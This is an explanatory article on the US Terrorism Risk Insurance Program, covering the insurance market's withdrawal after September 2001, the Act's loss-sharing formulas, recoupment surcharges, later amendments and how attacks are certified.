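# The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program as a Model for Insuring Risks Without Loss Data

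## Why did insurers stop covering terrorism after September 2001?

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) is a US government program that shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Congress created it through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA), and the Treasury runs it. The law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. In return, the government promises to pay part of the insured losses above a set level, an arrangement called a backstop, and charges insurers nothing in advance. Congress meant the program to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. In April 2026, senators introduced a bill to extend it by another seven years, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). The Treasury has never paid out anything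 because no Treasury Secretary has certified an attack under the Act, Webel told a House subcommittee in *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* (2025).

Insurers had almost no past terrorism claims from which to work out a price, so the program also interests people who worry about cyberattacks, pandemics and accidents involving artificial intelligence. Whether its design suits those risks depends partly on what went wrong in 2001, and the people involved disagreed about that from the start.

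### How insurance works

An insurer collects a small, certain payment from many customers and pays a large sum to the few who suffer a loss. This is called pooling, and the larger the group, the more predictable its average loss. Suppose 10,000 building owners each have a one-in-1,000 chance every year of a fire that does $10 million of damage, enough to ruin any one of them. Together they can expect ten fires a year, costing $100 million, or $10,000 per owner. In about nineteen years out of twenty, the number of fires will fall between four and sixteen. With a million owners, the expected number is 1,000, and the actual number typically differs from it by only about 32, or 3 percent.

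The premium has three parts. The first is the expected loss, which is the chance of a claim multiplied by its size, here $10,000. The second is the expense of selling policies and handling claims. The third is the cost of capital. An insurer must hold money beyond its premiums, called surplus, to get through bad years, and the investors who supply it want a return.

The cost of capital is a modest part of the premium for ordinary fires, but for rare and enormous losses it can be much larger than the other parts. Suppose an insurer promises to pay $1 billion if an event occurs, and the event has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year. The expected loss is $10 million a year. But the insurer needs the whole $1 billion available, and if investors want 10 percent a year more than the money earns in safe bonds, the capital costs $100 million a year. Before expenses, the customer pays $110 million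 a year, eleven times the expected loss, even though the odds are known.

Insurers reduce that cost by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for their own losses. A global reinsurer can use much of the same capital to cover both Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, since the two seldom strike in the same year. Speaking for Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Hillman (2002) told Congress in *Terrorism Insurance* that reinsurance also lets an insurer accept a large risk without exposing itself to bankruptcy from a single event.

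All these calculations start from a probability, the one in 1,000 or one in 100. Insurers usually estimate it from past claims, which are called their loss record or actuarial history.

### Unknown frequency, extreme severity and correlated losses

People in the industry called terrorism "uninsurable" after the attacks. The word covers three separate difficulties, and they have different remedies.

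One reason insurers stopped covering terrorism was that nobody knew how often attacks would come. *Economic Perspectives on Terrorism Insurance* (2002), a study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, lists the costliest terrorist attacks since 1970. Before September 11, the costliest was a 1993 bombing in the City of London, at $907 million in 2001 dollars. The nine largest earlier losses totaled $4.1 billion, about a tenth of the estimated cost of September 11. One attack on the new scale in 32 years is consistent with a true rate anywhere between once in six years and once in more than a thousand years, at the 95 percent confidence level. Even that range assumes a constant danger, but terrorists, unlike hurricanes, change their methods and targets in response to defenses. Webel adds that governments keep much of what they know about the threat secret.

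Even an insurer that knew an attack would come exactly once in fifty years might be unable to pay for it. Hurricane Andrew, the costliest US disaster before 2001, had cost insurers $19.6 billion in 2001 dollars, according to the Joint Economic Committee, while most analysts expected September 11 to cost $40 billion to $50 billion. The industry had a surplus of about $300 billion when the attacks happened, but one analyst estimated that only $100 billion of it backed high-risk commercial targets. The committee also cited an estimate that a circle with a radius of 1,000 meters held about $50 billion of value in two parts of Manhattan and in Chicago, Los Angeles and San Francisco.

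Pooling fails when losses are highly correlated, meaning that they strike many policyholders at once. If any fire burned all 10,000 owners' buildings in the earlier example, the expected loss per owner would still be $10,000, but the insurer would pay nothing in 999 years out of 1,000 and $100 billion in the other. If each policy's loss has variance σ² and every pair of policies has correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss over n policies is σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n. As n grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ², so selling more policies cannot reduce the variance below ρσ².

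Severe losses are not always correlated. A lost satellite is a severe loss that affects one policy, while a hailstorm produces thousands of small claims at once. The losses of September 11 were both severe and correlated. The attacks destroyed or damaged ten buildings around the towers and led to claims on several kinds of policy. The Joint Economic Committee expected liability to account for 34 percent of the insured loss, business interruption for 25 percent, property for 21 percent, and workers' compensation and life insurance for most of the rest. Share prices also fell, so insurers lost money on their investments just as the claims arrived, as a Treasury official told Congress (PropertyCasualty360, *Lack Of Terrorism Cover Lamented*, 2002).

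Better data or models would help insurers estimate how often attacks will occur, which more money alone would not do. Severity calls for more capital, or a limit on what any insurer must pay, because even a perfect estimate of frequency would not provide the money for a $50 billion claim. Correlated losses have to be spread across other regions, other perils or other years. A government has an advantage at spreading them over years because it can borrow after a disaster and repay over decades.

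### From free cover to exclusion

Before the attacks, most commercial policies covered terrorism by default. Insurers thought the risk was so low that they didn't name it in their policies or charge specifically for it.

Estimates of the insured losses from the attacks vary by source and date. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts them at about $59 billion in 2024 dollars and says reinsurers reimbursed insurers for about two-thirds of that. Forecasts in 2002 ranged from $30 billion to $70 billion because lawsuits could take years to settle. An industry estimate in Claims Journal (2007) found that insurers had paid $31.6 billion by 2007, or $35.9 billion in 2006 dollars. Inflation since 2006 accounts for most of the difference between the $35.9 billion and $59 billion figures.

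Within weeks, insurers and reinsurers told the GAO that they did not know how much to charge for terrorism cover, according to its report *Terrorism Insurance* (2001). Reinsurers stopped covering terrorism first. State regulators do not control their prices or terms, because they deal with insurance companies rather than the public, so they could easily exclude terrorism when their contracts came up for renewal, which for most was on January 1, 2002.

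Primary insurers, which sell policies to businesses, could not drop terrorism coverage as quickly as reinsurers. Their policies renewed throughout the year, they generally had to give 30 to 60 days' notice of a significant change, and in most states they needed a regulator's approval to change the wording of policies for small and medium-sized customers. Hillman estimated that an insurer might carry the risk for as much as a year after losing its reinsurance.

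The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy language for the industry, filed terrorism exclusions across the country. Its first version excluded all terrorism losses, however small, and regulators resisted it. After Congress adjourned in December 2001 without passing a terrorism insurance bill, the regulators' national association recommended a narrower version. *Terrorism Insurance* (Woodall, 2002), a Congressional Research Service paper, reports that this exclusion applied if an attack caused more than $25 million of insured damage, killed or seriously injured 50 or more people, or involved nuclear, biological or chemical materials. Related attacks within 72 hours counted as one attack.

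Under this arrangement, an insurer would pay in full after a $24 million bombing but pay nothing after a $26 million one. Regulators accepted this because they feared insolvencies more than gaps in coverage. Their association told the GAO that bearing a $25 million loss alone would threaten the solvency of each of 886 companies, about 44 percent of those writing commercial lines.

By late February 2002, 45 states had approved the exclusion. The other five, California, Florida, Georgia, New York and Texas, made up more than 35 percent of the commercial market. Their regulators objected that the definition of terrorism could include vandalism, that a minor incident in a city center would cause more than $25 million in losses, and that small businesses were least able to go without coverage.

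Even with approval, insurers could not exclude all terrorism losses. Nearly every state forbids them to exclude any cause of injury from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees hurt on the job. Some 30 states also required property policies to cover fire whatever its cause, so an insurer that excluded damage from a terrorist explosion would still have to pay for the resulting fire. Fire did most of the damage at the World Trade Center.

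### The evidence from stalled buildings

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from Hillman's testimony of February 2002. A firm with landmark office buildings in several cities had $1 billion of cover, including terrorism, until October 2001. Afterwards it found one insurer willing to quote, for at most $25 million. A New York contractor could not borrow to build a 30-story apartment building because the bank required terrorism cover and no insurer would sell it. The contractor would typically have hired 500 workers for the job. A prospective buyer of another building needed $300 million of cover and was quoted $6 million a year. It had budgeted $750,000 for all the building's insurance, and gave up the purchase.

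Some of the quotes allow a rough check on how much risk insurers were charging for. Dividing the cover by the premium gives how many years apart total losses would have to be for the premium to break even, ignoring expenses and capital. The first three quotes below come from Hillman and the other two from the Joint Economic Committee.

| Buyer | Terrorism cover | Yearly premium | Break-even interval |
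|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern shopping mall | $100 million | $750,000 | 133 years |
| Owner of over 100 ordinary East Coast buildings | $75 million | $1.125 million | 67 years |
| Buyer of a property with $75 million in annual rent | $300 million | $6 million | 50 years |
| New York hospital and charity group | $50 million | $4.24 million | 12 years |
| New York's transit authority | $70 million | $7.5 million | 9 years |

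The hospital group had $8.5 billion of assets, and damage to any one of its buildings could use up the $50 million limit, so the insurer was more likely to lose the full sum than it would be on a single mall. That explains part of the spread in prices. Still, a price that breaks even only if the policy pays out in full every nine or twelve years looks more like a charge for scarce capital and uncertainty about the risk than an estimate of how often attacks would occur.

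Hillman admitted that the GAO could not verify each account and that the cases did not support firm conclusions about the wider economy. To gauge how common the problem was, Congress had to rely on surveys by trade associations, nearly all of which were lobbying for a bill.

In a Mortgage Bankers Association survey, 25 firms reported that problems with terrorism insurance had canceled $3.7 billion of deals and delayed or repriced another $4.5 billion in the first half of 2002, according to the American Land Title Association's *More Than $8 Billion In Commercial Property Deals Killed, Delayed Or Changed* (2002). The Mortgage Bankers Association conceded that the weak economy had also slowed lending. The Bond Market Association counted $7 billion of suspended or canceled loans, about a tenth of the market for bonds backed by commercial mortgages. In September 2002, the Real Estate Roundtable,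 a group of owners and developers, reported $11.5 billion of affected transactions from about 30 respondents, according to the construction trade magazine ENR's *Survey* (2002).

The White House used a larger figure. The real estate industry estimated that developers had stalled or canceled more than $15.5 billion of projects in 17 states, according to Insurance Journal's *AAI Encouraged by President’s Stance on Terrorism Legislation* (2002). President Bush cited that sum along with 300,000 lost or waiting jobs in remarks that the Treasury published as *President Bush and Secretary O’Neill urge lawmakers to pass terrorism risk insurance*. The jobs number is questionable because it works out at one job for every $52,000 of projects, while a stalled $2 billion development in Las Vegas, which supporters of the bill often cited, was supposed to create 16,000 jobs, or one for every $125,000. The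 Roundtable's respondents reported only 1,520 affected jobs for their $11.5 billion. That must be far too low if much of the money was for construction, though many of the deals were purchases and refinancings that would have employed few builders.

In April 2002, however, the Federal Reserve, which was not promoting any legislation, asked loan officers at 56 large domestic banks and 21 branches of foreign banks about lending on landmark buildings, stadiums and big shopping malls. Its *Senior Loan Officer Opinion Survey on Bank Lending Practices* (2002) reports that, among domestic banks that had received loan applications for such properties since the attacks, 90 percent were rejecting them at about the same rate as before. Almost three-quarters of domestic banks required terrorism cover on fewer than a tenth of these loans. In PropertyCasualty360's *Loans Still Coming Despite Terror Risks*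 (2002), insurers replied that the rating agency Moody's was planning to downgrade bonds backed by commercial mortgages unless Congress acted.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Six of the domestic banks required terrorism cover on more than 90 percent of high-profile loans, and they held about 8 percent of all US commercial real estate loans. GMAC Commercial Holding, which had made $20 billion of loans in 2001, stopped lending on landmark projects that lacked cover. The damage was probably real and concentrated in large city-center towers financed by lenders who meant to sell the debt to bond investors. A bank lending $5 million on a suburban warehouse had never asked about terrorism cover and did not start asking. The 2002 evidence does not establish a nationwide credit squeeze, and the recession that began in March 2001 would have stopped some of these projects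 anyway.

### What Congress considered

In November 2001 the House passed a bill under which the government would lend money to insurers after an attack and recover it through assessments on the industry and surcharges on policyholders. The Senate preferred that the government pay a share of losses outright. Las Vegas Sun's *Terror insurance at issue* (2002) reported that by October 2002 negotiators were still trying to reconcile the House's loans for claims above $10 billion with the Senate's payments, which insurers would not have to return. They also disagreed about liability, which Woodall names as a major point of contention. The House bill barred punitive damages against parties not involved in an attack and capped lawyers' fees, on the argument that taxpayers who help pay for losses should not pay for litigation too.

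The Consumer Federation of America opposed a broad program and wanted the industry to bear at least the first $25 billion of losses. Above that, it wanted the government to reinsure individual large properties for losses beyond $500 million to $1 billion, with repayment, according to PropertyCasualty360's *CFA Says Terror Insurance Battle Is Already Won* (2002). The Joint Economic Committee raised the possibility of an industry-run pool, which would have needed relief from antitrust law.

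Congress could also have done nothing and voted aid after the next attack. The committee's study argued that any government would step in rather than allow mass bankruptcies, and that a rescue put together in haste would cost more. Hillman added that insurers already have adjusters and payment systems, and that if the government stepped in after they had left the market, it would have to build its own while victims waited.

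The Act that President Bush signed on November 26, 2002 took the Senate's outright payments and added partial recovery through later surcharges. Congress set out its reasons in section 101, which the U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* reproduces. According to the fourth finding, financial institutions lacked the information to make "statistically valid estimates" of the likelihood and cost of future attacks. According to the fifth, insurers who respond by ending cover or raising premiums steeply could hamper construction and push up rents.

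The stated purposes instead emphasize a temporary program that keeps insurance available and affordable, and a "transitional period" in which private markets can stabilize, resume pricing and build capacity to absorb losses. Insurers may well rebuild capital over time, but three years is much less likely to give them a usable record of events that may come once in a generation, so they would probably have to learn to price without one. Congress hoped for something like this, since its sixth finding refers to the industry developing new systems and products in the meantime.

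### Missing money or missing information?

J. Robert Hunter, the Consumer Federation's director of insurance, argued throughout 2002 that the market was recovering by itself. The federation had proposed a federal reinsurance scheme in October 2001, but by January Hunter said that the industry had more capital than before the attacks (Brostoff, *Hunter*, 2002). By August the federation had withdrawn its support for a broad program, arguing that cover was widely available, rates were falling and banks were lending freely (CU Times, *CFA report says there is no terrorism insurance crisis*, 2002).

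There is considerable support for the view that insurers stopped covering terrorism because of a temporary shortage of capital. After a catastrophe drains insurers' capital, prices jump and attract new money, as happened after Hurricane Andrew. By Woodall's account, reinsurers raised about $25 billion within months of the September 2001 attacks from investors hoping for returns of 25 to 30 percent. Premiums in many commercial lines were rising by about 30 percent on average, at least twice what forecasters had expected before the attacks, which is consistent with a general shortage of capital. Insurers had also begun selling separate terrorism policies, which were expensive, with limits of $75 million to $500 million.

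Insurers disputed the arithmetic, saying in Insurance Journal (2002) that their surplus had ended 2001 more than $27 billion lower than a year earlier and that the new money was going to offshore reinsurers, which mostly declined to commit it to terrorism cover. Insurers wanted a federal guarantee, so they had reason to be pessimistic in public. But a spokesman for the Risk and Insurance Management Society, whose members buy insurance for large companies, also denied that terrorism cover was widely available. In a September survey by an association of building owners, 26 percent of respondents could not get it at any price, according to Buildings' *Terrorism Insurance Survey*.

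Reinsurers mostly used their $25 billion of new capital to cover risks they knew how to price, which paid unusually well at the time, rather than terrorism, which they did not know how to price. This is the most telling fact in the dispute, because if money had been the only thing lacking, the new capital should have eased the shortage of terrorism cover along with the shortages of other cover.

Unknown frequency cannot be the whole explanation either. Under the approved exclusion, insurers still covered attacks that did less than $25 million of damage, though they knew no more about how often those would occur. They had not chosen to keep this coverage, since their first filing excluded all attacks, but they kept selling the policies. Insurers can manage uncertainty about a loss they could survive, but they have reason to stop selling coverage when the loss could bankrupt them and reinsurers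 will no longer share it.

On that reading, the withdrawal had a temporary cause and a lasting one. More time without a federal guarantee would have shown how far the market could recover once the temporary cause was gone, but the Act introduced the guarantee after fourteen months. The industry's surplus has since roughly doubled in real terms, but Webel sees little apparent success in building a private replacement. The market has been without the guarantee only once since then, when the program lapsed for 12 days at the start of 2015. The lapse activated terrorism exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators in case it happened.

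## How does the program divide a loss?

Private insurers sell terrorism cover to businesses and pay the claims. If the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, insurers ask the Treasury to repay part of the cost. The amount repaid depends on the insurer's size, the industry's total losses for the calendar year and several figures in the Act that Congress has changed over time.

The current figures below apply to 2026. In December 2026, Congress sent the president a bill to extend the program to 2034, according to *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk* (Hemenway, 2026). In September, the House and Senate versions still differed on key thresholds, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

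### The offer and the refusal

Section 103(c) of the Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in every commercial policy of a type the program includes. Under the amended text published by the U.S. Treasury, this cover must not "differ materially" from what the policy provides for other causes of loss. If a policy would pay up to $50 million after an accidental gas explosion, the insurer must also offer up to $50 million after a bombing. Insurers must make this offer with each new policy and at each renewal.

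The program includes most of the insurance businesses buy for property, liability to the public, injured employees, ships and aircraft. It excludes life, health, homeowners', commercial vehicle, medical malpractice and most other professional liability insurance. Insurers earned $327.0 billion in premiums from the eligible lines in 2025, according to the Federal Insurance Office.

An insurer can meet its duty to offer terrorism cover even if few customers would accept the price. The Treasury's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), require the terms other than price to match those of the insurer's other cover, and leave any limit on price to the states. The rules also let an insurer keep its usual exclusions. Most commercial policies exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological damage whether or not terrorists cause it, so the terrorism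 cover can exclude it too. Webel thinks that an attack with such a weapon is the most likely way for terrorists to cause a very large loss, and that most businesses with terrorism cover may have no protection against one.

When the Act took effect, it also voided the terrorism exclusions that 45 states had approved over the previous year. An insurer could restore an exclusion in an existing policy only if the customer agreed in writing or failed to pay the extra premium after at least 30 days' notice.

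Federal law doesn't require businesses to buy terrorism cover, although a lender may insist on it and state law requires workers' compensation policies to include it. If a customer turns down the full offer and state law allows it, the insurer can offer less, such as $10 million of cover on a $50 million policy, but doesn't have to. A business without terrorism cover gets nothing from the program after an attack, because the Treasury only shares losses that an insurer has agreed to cover.

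Insurers must show the terrorism premium on a separate line and disclose the government's share of losses and the $100 billion cap, so that customers can judge the offer. An insurer that does not make these disclosures cannot claim federal money for losses under that policy.

The insurer keeps the whole terrorism premium, except what it chooses to spend on private reinsurance. It pays the Treasury nothing in advance for federal coverage, whereas a private reinsurer would charge every year. Whether this is a subsidy is disputed. Because the government sets no price beforehand, Congress could create the program without anyone estimating how often attacks would occur. If the government has to recover money after an attack, it will know roughly how much it has spent. Insurers still need an estimate of attack frequency, or some substitute, to price the risk they keep.

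### The deductible and the trigger

An insurer's deductible is 20 percent of its direct earned premium in the eligible lines during the previous calendar year. "Direct" premium is the amount before the insurer pays any of it to reinsurers. "Earned" premium is the part that covers time already passed, so an insurer has earned half of the annual premium on a policy that is six months old.

The calculation uses the premium for everything those policies cover, including fires, storms and lawsuits, and it includes customers who refused terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office estimates that terrorism premiums have made up between 1 and 2 percent of eligible premium since 2003. An average insurer's deductible therefore equals between ten and twenty years of its terrorism premiums.

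The deductible also depends on the size of an insurer's business rather than its exposure to terrorism. An insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium has a $200 million deductible whether its customers own warehouses in Nebraska or towers in midtown Manhattan. The Treasury treats companies under common control as one insurer, so a large group can't shrink its deductible by insuring its riskiest buildings through a small subsidiary.

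If every insurer used up its deductible in 2026, the total would be about $65 billion, or 20 percent of the $327.0 billion in premiums earned in 2025. That is more than the September 11 attacks cost insurers, even after adjusting for inflation. An attack as costly as September 11 could therefore, in principle, leave the Treasury with nothing to pay if the losses fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums. But Webel considers it nearly impossible for an attack to affect every insurer, because many smaller ones work in separate parts of the country, and expects federal payments to begin well below $65 billion.

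The program also has a trigger, which means the government pays nothing unless certified attacks cause more than $200 million of insured losses in a calendar year. Losses from separate attacks in the same year are added together, so attacks in March and June that each cost insurers $150 million would pass the trigger. If the attacks happened in December and January instead, neither year's losses would be large enough.

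Once the industry's losses pass the $200 million trigger, the Treasury counts all of each insurer's losses above that insurer's own deductible. It does not subtract the trigger as a second deductible.

### The 80 percent federal share

The government pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the remaining 20 percent as a co-payment. Suppose an insurer had eligible premium D last year and has insured losses L this year. If the industry's losses are above the trigger and below the cap, the two sides pay:

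Insurer: min(L, 0.2D) + 0.2 × max(L − 0.2D, 0)

Government: 0.8 × max(L − 0.2D, 0)

The first term in the insurer's line is the deductible, or the whole loss if the loss is smaller. The second term is the co-payment, which is zero until the loss exceeds the deductible.

An insurer with D = $1 billion and losses of L = $500 million has a deductible of $200 million, which leaves $300 million to share. On top of its deductible, the insurer pays 20 percent of that $300 million, or $60 million, for a total of $260 million. The government pays the other $240 million.

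For any loss above the deductible, the insurer pays 0.16D + 0.2L. As the loss grows, the insurer pays a smaller percentage of it but a larger dollar amount. That amount reaches a full year's eligible premium when L is 4.2 times D, or $4.2 billion for this insurer. The federal share reduces the danger that a single attack will bankrupt an insurer, but the insurer still has to watch how much property it covers on any one block.

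An insurer may buy private reinsurance for its deductible and co-payment without losing federal money, as long as its total recoveries do not exceed its losses. Any excess normally goes back to the Treasury. The Treasury also subtracts any other federal disaster aid that has already paid for the same loss.

Because each insurer has its own deductible, the government's payment depends heavily on how a loss is divided among insurers. If the $500 million loss in the example were split evenly among five insurers of the same size, each would lose $100 million, which is less than its $200 million deductible, and the government would pay nothing.

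The trigger matters mainly to smaller insurers. Webel reports that about 60 insurers have deductibles above $200 million, so industry losses must have passed the trigger by the time any of them qualifies for federal money. A smaller insurer might exceed its deductible by a wide margin and still get nothing because industry losses are below the trigger.

Suppose an insurer with $100 million of eligible premium, and therefore a $20 million deductible, loses $150 million in a bombing that costs other insurers $45 million. The total of $195 million is below the trigger, so the small insurer pays the whole $150 million, more than its premium for the year. If the other insurers had lost $10 million more, the total would have been $205 million, and the government would have paid $104 million of the small insurer's loss, leaving it to pay $46 million.

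Sharing losses also gives an insurer less reason to control its claims. Once it passes its deductible, it pays only 20 cents of each further dollar, so it has less to gain from resisting an inflated demand. The Treasury can audit claims, and large liability settlements need its advance approval. The thresholds are $2 million per claimant for injury or death and $10 million for property damage. If an insurer settles without approval, it generally can't count the settlement toward its deductible or its claim for federal money.

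The rules are meant to keep an insurer from running out of cash while it waits for federal money. The insurer must notify the Treasury when its losses reach half of its deductible. Once it has paid out more than the deductible, it can request federal money in advance for claims it is about to pay. It must pass that money on within five business days.

### Losses above the cap

The $100 billion cap applies to all insured losses from certified attacks in a calendar year, including the parts that insurers pay. Above the cap, the government and every insurer that has met its deductible stop paying, so policyholders bear the remaining losses.

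The Treasury divides the shortfall by setting the percentage of each claim that insurers must pay. If insured losses came to $150 billion, the percentage would be roughly two-thirds, and a business with a valid claim for $30 million would receive about $20 million.

The insurer and the government then apply the usual formula to the reduced amount. Suppose the insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium faced claims of $3 billion in such a year. It would settle them for $2 billion, paying $560 million itself while the government paid $1.44 billion. Its customers would lose the other $1 billion, even though they had paid for full cover. The same reduction applies to workers' compensation policies, which have no dollar limit under state law.

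An insurer that has not met its deductible gets less relief because it remains liable for its customers' full losses until its payments reach the deductible. Two businesses with identical damage could therefore recover different fractions of their losses, depending on which insurer they chose.

The reduction does not affect claims that an insurer and a customer have settled in full by the date it begins. A customer who has received part of the money by then keeps it, even if it is more than the reduced amount. This would reward whoever settled fastest in the first weeks after a huge attack. Therefore, if the Treasury expects losses to pass the cap but can't yet calculate a percentage, it may suspend payments for up to two weeks, or set a deliberately low temporary percentage and let insurers top up the payments later. It must tell Congress within 15 days of certifying an attack whether it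 expects losses above $100 billion.

The original Act allowed Congress to require insurers to pay some of the losses above the cap. Congress gave up that option in 2007, which made the insurers' worst case easier to calculate. Congress could still vote to compensate victims for losses above the cap, but the Act does not guarantee them any money.

### Recovering the money afterwards

The government recovers some or all of its payments by adding a surcharge to commercial insurance policies in later years. The amount it must recover depends on the industry retention amount, which the Treasury calculates each year by averaging the industry's combined deductibles over three years. The retention amount for 2026 is $58.7 billion.

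Let A be that yearly figure, T the industry's total insured losses, and U the part of those losses that insurers bear through deductibles and co-payments. Section 103(e) sets the mandatory amount at:

min(A, T) − U

If U is larger than A, the mandatory amount is zero. The Treasury must then collect 140 percent of the result.

Suppose an attack in 2026 causes $20 billion of insured losses. Insurers bear $12 billion, and the government pays the remaining $8 billion. Because total losses are below the retention amount, the government has to recover all $8 billion. It must collect 140 percent of that amount, so policyholders pay $11.2 billion.

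If the losses are $100 billion and insurers bear $50 billion, the calculation starts from $58.7 billion instead of the full loss. The government must therefore recover $8.7 billion, and the surcharges come to about $12.2 billion. Taxpayers bear the other $41.3 billion of federal spending unless the Treasury Secretary chooses to recover it.

The table adds two further cases. In each, every affected insurer has exceeded its deductible. All figures are in billions of dollars.

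| Insured losses | Combined deductibles of affected insurers | Insurers bear | Government pays | Mandatory amount | Surcharges at 140% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 11.2 |
| 58.7 | 10 | 19.7 | 39 | 39 | 54.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 | 72 | 30.7 | 43 |
| 100 | 37.5 | 50 | 50 | 8.7 | 12.2 |

In the middle rows, policyholders owe less after a $100 billion attack than after a $58.7 billion one if the same insurers are affected. Once losses exceed the retention amount, the government does not have to recover the extra money it spends, but insurers' co-payments keep growing and reduce the amount it must recover.

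According to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Risk Insurance*, the government would not be required to recoup its payments once losses were high enough. Under the 2026 figures, losses below the $100 billion cap can reach that level only if the affected insurers have combined deductibles of at least $48.4 billion, about three-quarters of the industry total. If the losses were concentrated among insurers with smaller combined deductibles, the government would always have to recover some of its payments.

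The surcharge is a percentage of the premium on every policy in the eligible lines. Policyholders owe it even if they refused terrorism cover, and even if their insurer never received federal money. A warehouse owner in Nebraska who turned down the cover would help repay the cost of an attack on Manhattan. The Act tells the Secretary to consider the effect on city centers, small businesses and rural areas when setting the surcharge, so rates can vary. But the Treasury must use further surcharges to recover any mandatory money it forgoes through these adjustments.

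In the $20 billion example, the surcharges would equal about 3.4 percent of one year's eligible premium. In the second row of the table, they would equal about a sixth of it. For any attack after 2023, the Treasury must collect the mandatory amount by September 30, 2029. It would have had more than five years to do so after an attack in January 2024, but would have about 21 months after one in December 2027. Webel notes that the deadline matches the ten-year period over which the Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the last extension. Money recovered after that date would not have counted in the estimate.

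The Secretary may recover more than the mandatory amount, but must weigh the cost to taxpayers against the state of the insurance market and the effect on smaller businesses. These optional surcharges can't exceed 3 percent of premium a year. Congress removed the same limit from the mandatory surcharges in 2007. At 2025 premiums, 3 percent would raise about $9.8 billion a year, so recovering the $41.3 billion in the example above would take more than four years.

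The program divides a loss according to its size. The industry pays for small losses by itself. For medium-sized losses, the government in effect lends insurers the money and recovers it from all commercial policyholders, much as the House had wanted in 2001. For the largest losses alone, it makes the kind of payment the Senate preferred, which it does not have to recover in full. Apart from those payments, the government mainly helps by spreading correlated losses over later years and over businesses that the attack did not affect.

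### How Congress changed the terms

In 2003, the program's first full year, the deductible was 7 percent, the government paid 90 percent of losses above it, and there was no trigger. On those terms, the insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium and $500 million of losses would have paid $113 million (a $70 million deductible and a $43 million co-payment), compared with $260 million today. The government would have paid the other $387 million.

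Congress phased in most of the changes, raising the insurers' share a little each year. The last column of the table shows what the same insurer would have paid toward the same $500 million loss in the final year of each law's schedule.

| Law | Program expires at end of | Deductible | Federal share | Trigger | Yearly industry retention amount | Mandatory amount collected at | Insurer's part of a $500 million loss |
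|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | 7%, then 10%, then 15% | 90% | None | $10 billion, rising to $15 billion | 100% | $185 million |
| 2005 | 2007 | 17.5%, then 20% | 90%, then 85% | $50 million, then $100 million | $25 billion, then $27.5 billion | 100% | $245 million |
| 2007 | 2014 | 20% | 85% | $100 million | $27.5 billion | 133% | $245 million |
| 2015 | 2020 | 20% | 85%, falling to 80% | $100 million, rising to $200 million | $29.5 billion, rising to $37.5 billion, then the three-year average of deductibles | 140% | $260 million |
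| 2019 | 2027 | 20% | 80% | $200 million | Three-year average of deductibles | 140% | $260 million |

The cap stayed at $100 billion throughout. The 2005 law also removed several lines of insurance from the program, including commercial vehicles, burglary and most professional liability.

The higher deductible accounts for about four-fifths of the increase from $113 million to $260 million, and it had reached its present level by 2007. Later laws did more to change who ultimately pays. In the earlier example of a $20 billion attack, the affected insurers have $50 billion of eligible premium between them. Under the 2003 terms, they would have paid $5.15 billion and the government $14.85 billion. The government would have had to recoup only $4.85 billion of that, leaving taxpayers with a cost of $10 billion. Under the 2026 terms, the government would pay $8 billion and collect $11.2 billion,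 which is $3.2 billion more than it paid.

The program has also changed without any vote, because deductibles rise automatically with premiums while the cap is fixed at $100 billion. Webel calculates that $100 billion in 2002 had the buying power of nearly $180 billion in 2025, so an attack that is smaller in real terms would now leave policyholders with unpaid claims. The industry's combined deductibles have grown to about 65 percent of the cap. If a $100 billion loss fell on all insurers in proportion to their premiums, the government would pay only about $28 billion, compared with $72 billion in the concentrated case above. If eligible premiums grew by a little over half and Congress left the terms alone, the combined deductibles would reach $100 billion, and a loss spread that evenly would never bring in federal money.

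## Which attacks count, and who decides?

The government shares no losses until the Treasury Secretary certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism. That decision can also determine whether a business that turned down terrorism cover has any insurance for the damage. No Secretary had certified an attack by late September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

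### The test in the Act

Section 102 of the Act, in the amended text from the U.S. Treasury, lets the Secretary certify an attack only if it meets these conditions:

- It was violent, or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure.
- It caused damage in the United States, to certain US aircraft or ships, or at a US diplomatic mission.
- One or more people committed it as part of an effort to coerce the civilian population, or to influence US policy or government conduct by coercion.
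- It caused more than $5 million of losses in property and casualty insurance, the broad category that includes the program's commercial lines.

The Secretary must also find the attack "to be an act of terrorism". This requirement is circular and leaves room for judgment even when an attack meets every other condition.

The third condition is the hardest to apply because it depends on motive. A mass shooting motivated by a private grudge does not meet it, however large the insured loss, and neither does a store bombing meant to extort money. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025) points out that many cyberattacks would fail for the same reason.

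The $5 million floor has not changed since 2002, and Webel calculates that it would be nearly $9 million in 2025 if Congress had adjusted it for inflation. In 2021 the Treasury clarified that losses count toward the floor even if an exclusion or a customer's deductible means insurers do not have to pay them. The Federal Insurance Office explains that the floor measures the size of the event, not what insurers owe.

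The Secretary cannot certify an act committed in the course of a war that Congress has declared. This exclusion is narrow, since Congress last declared war in 1942 and has authorized later conflicts in other ways. It does not apply to workers' compensation, where insurers cannot exclude war injuries and would otherwise have to pay the claims without federal help.

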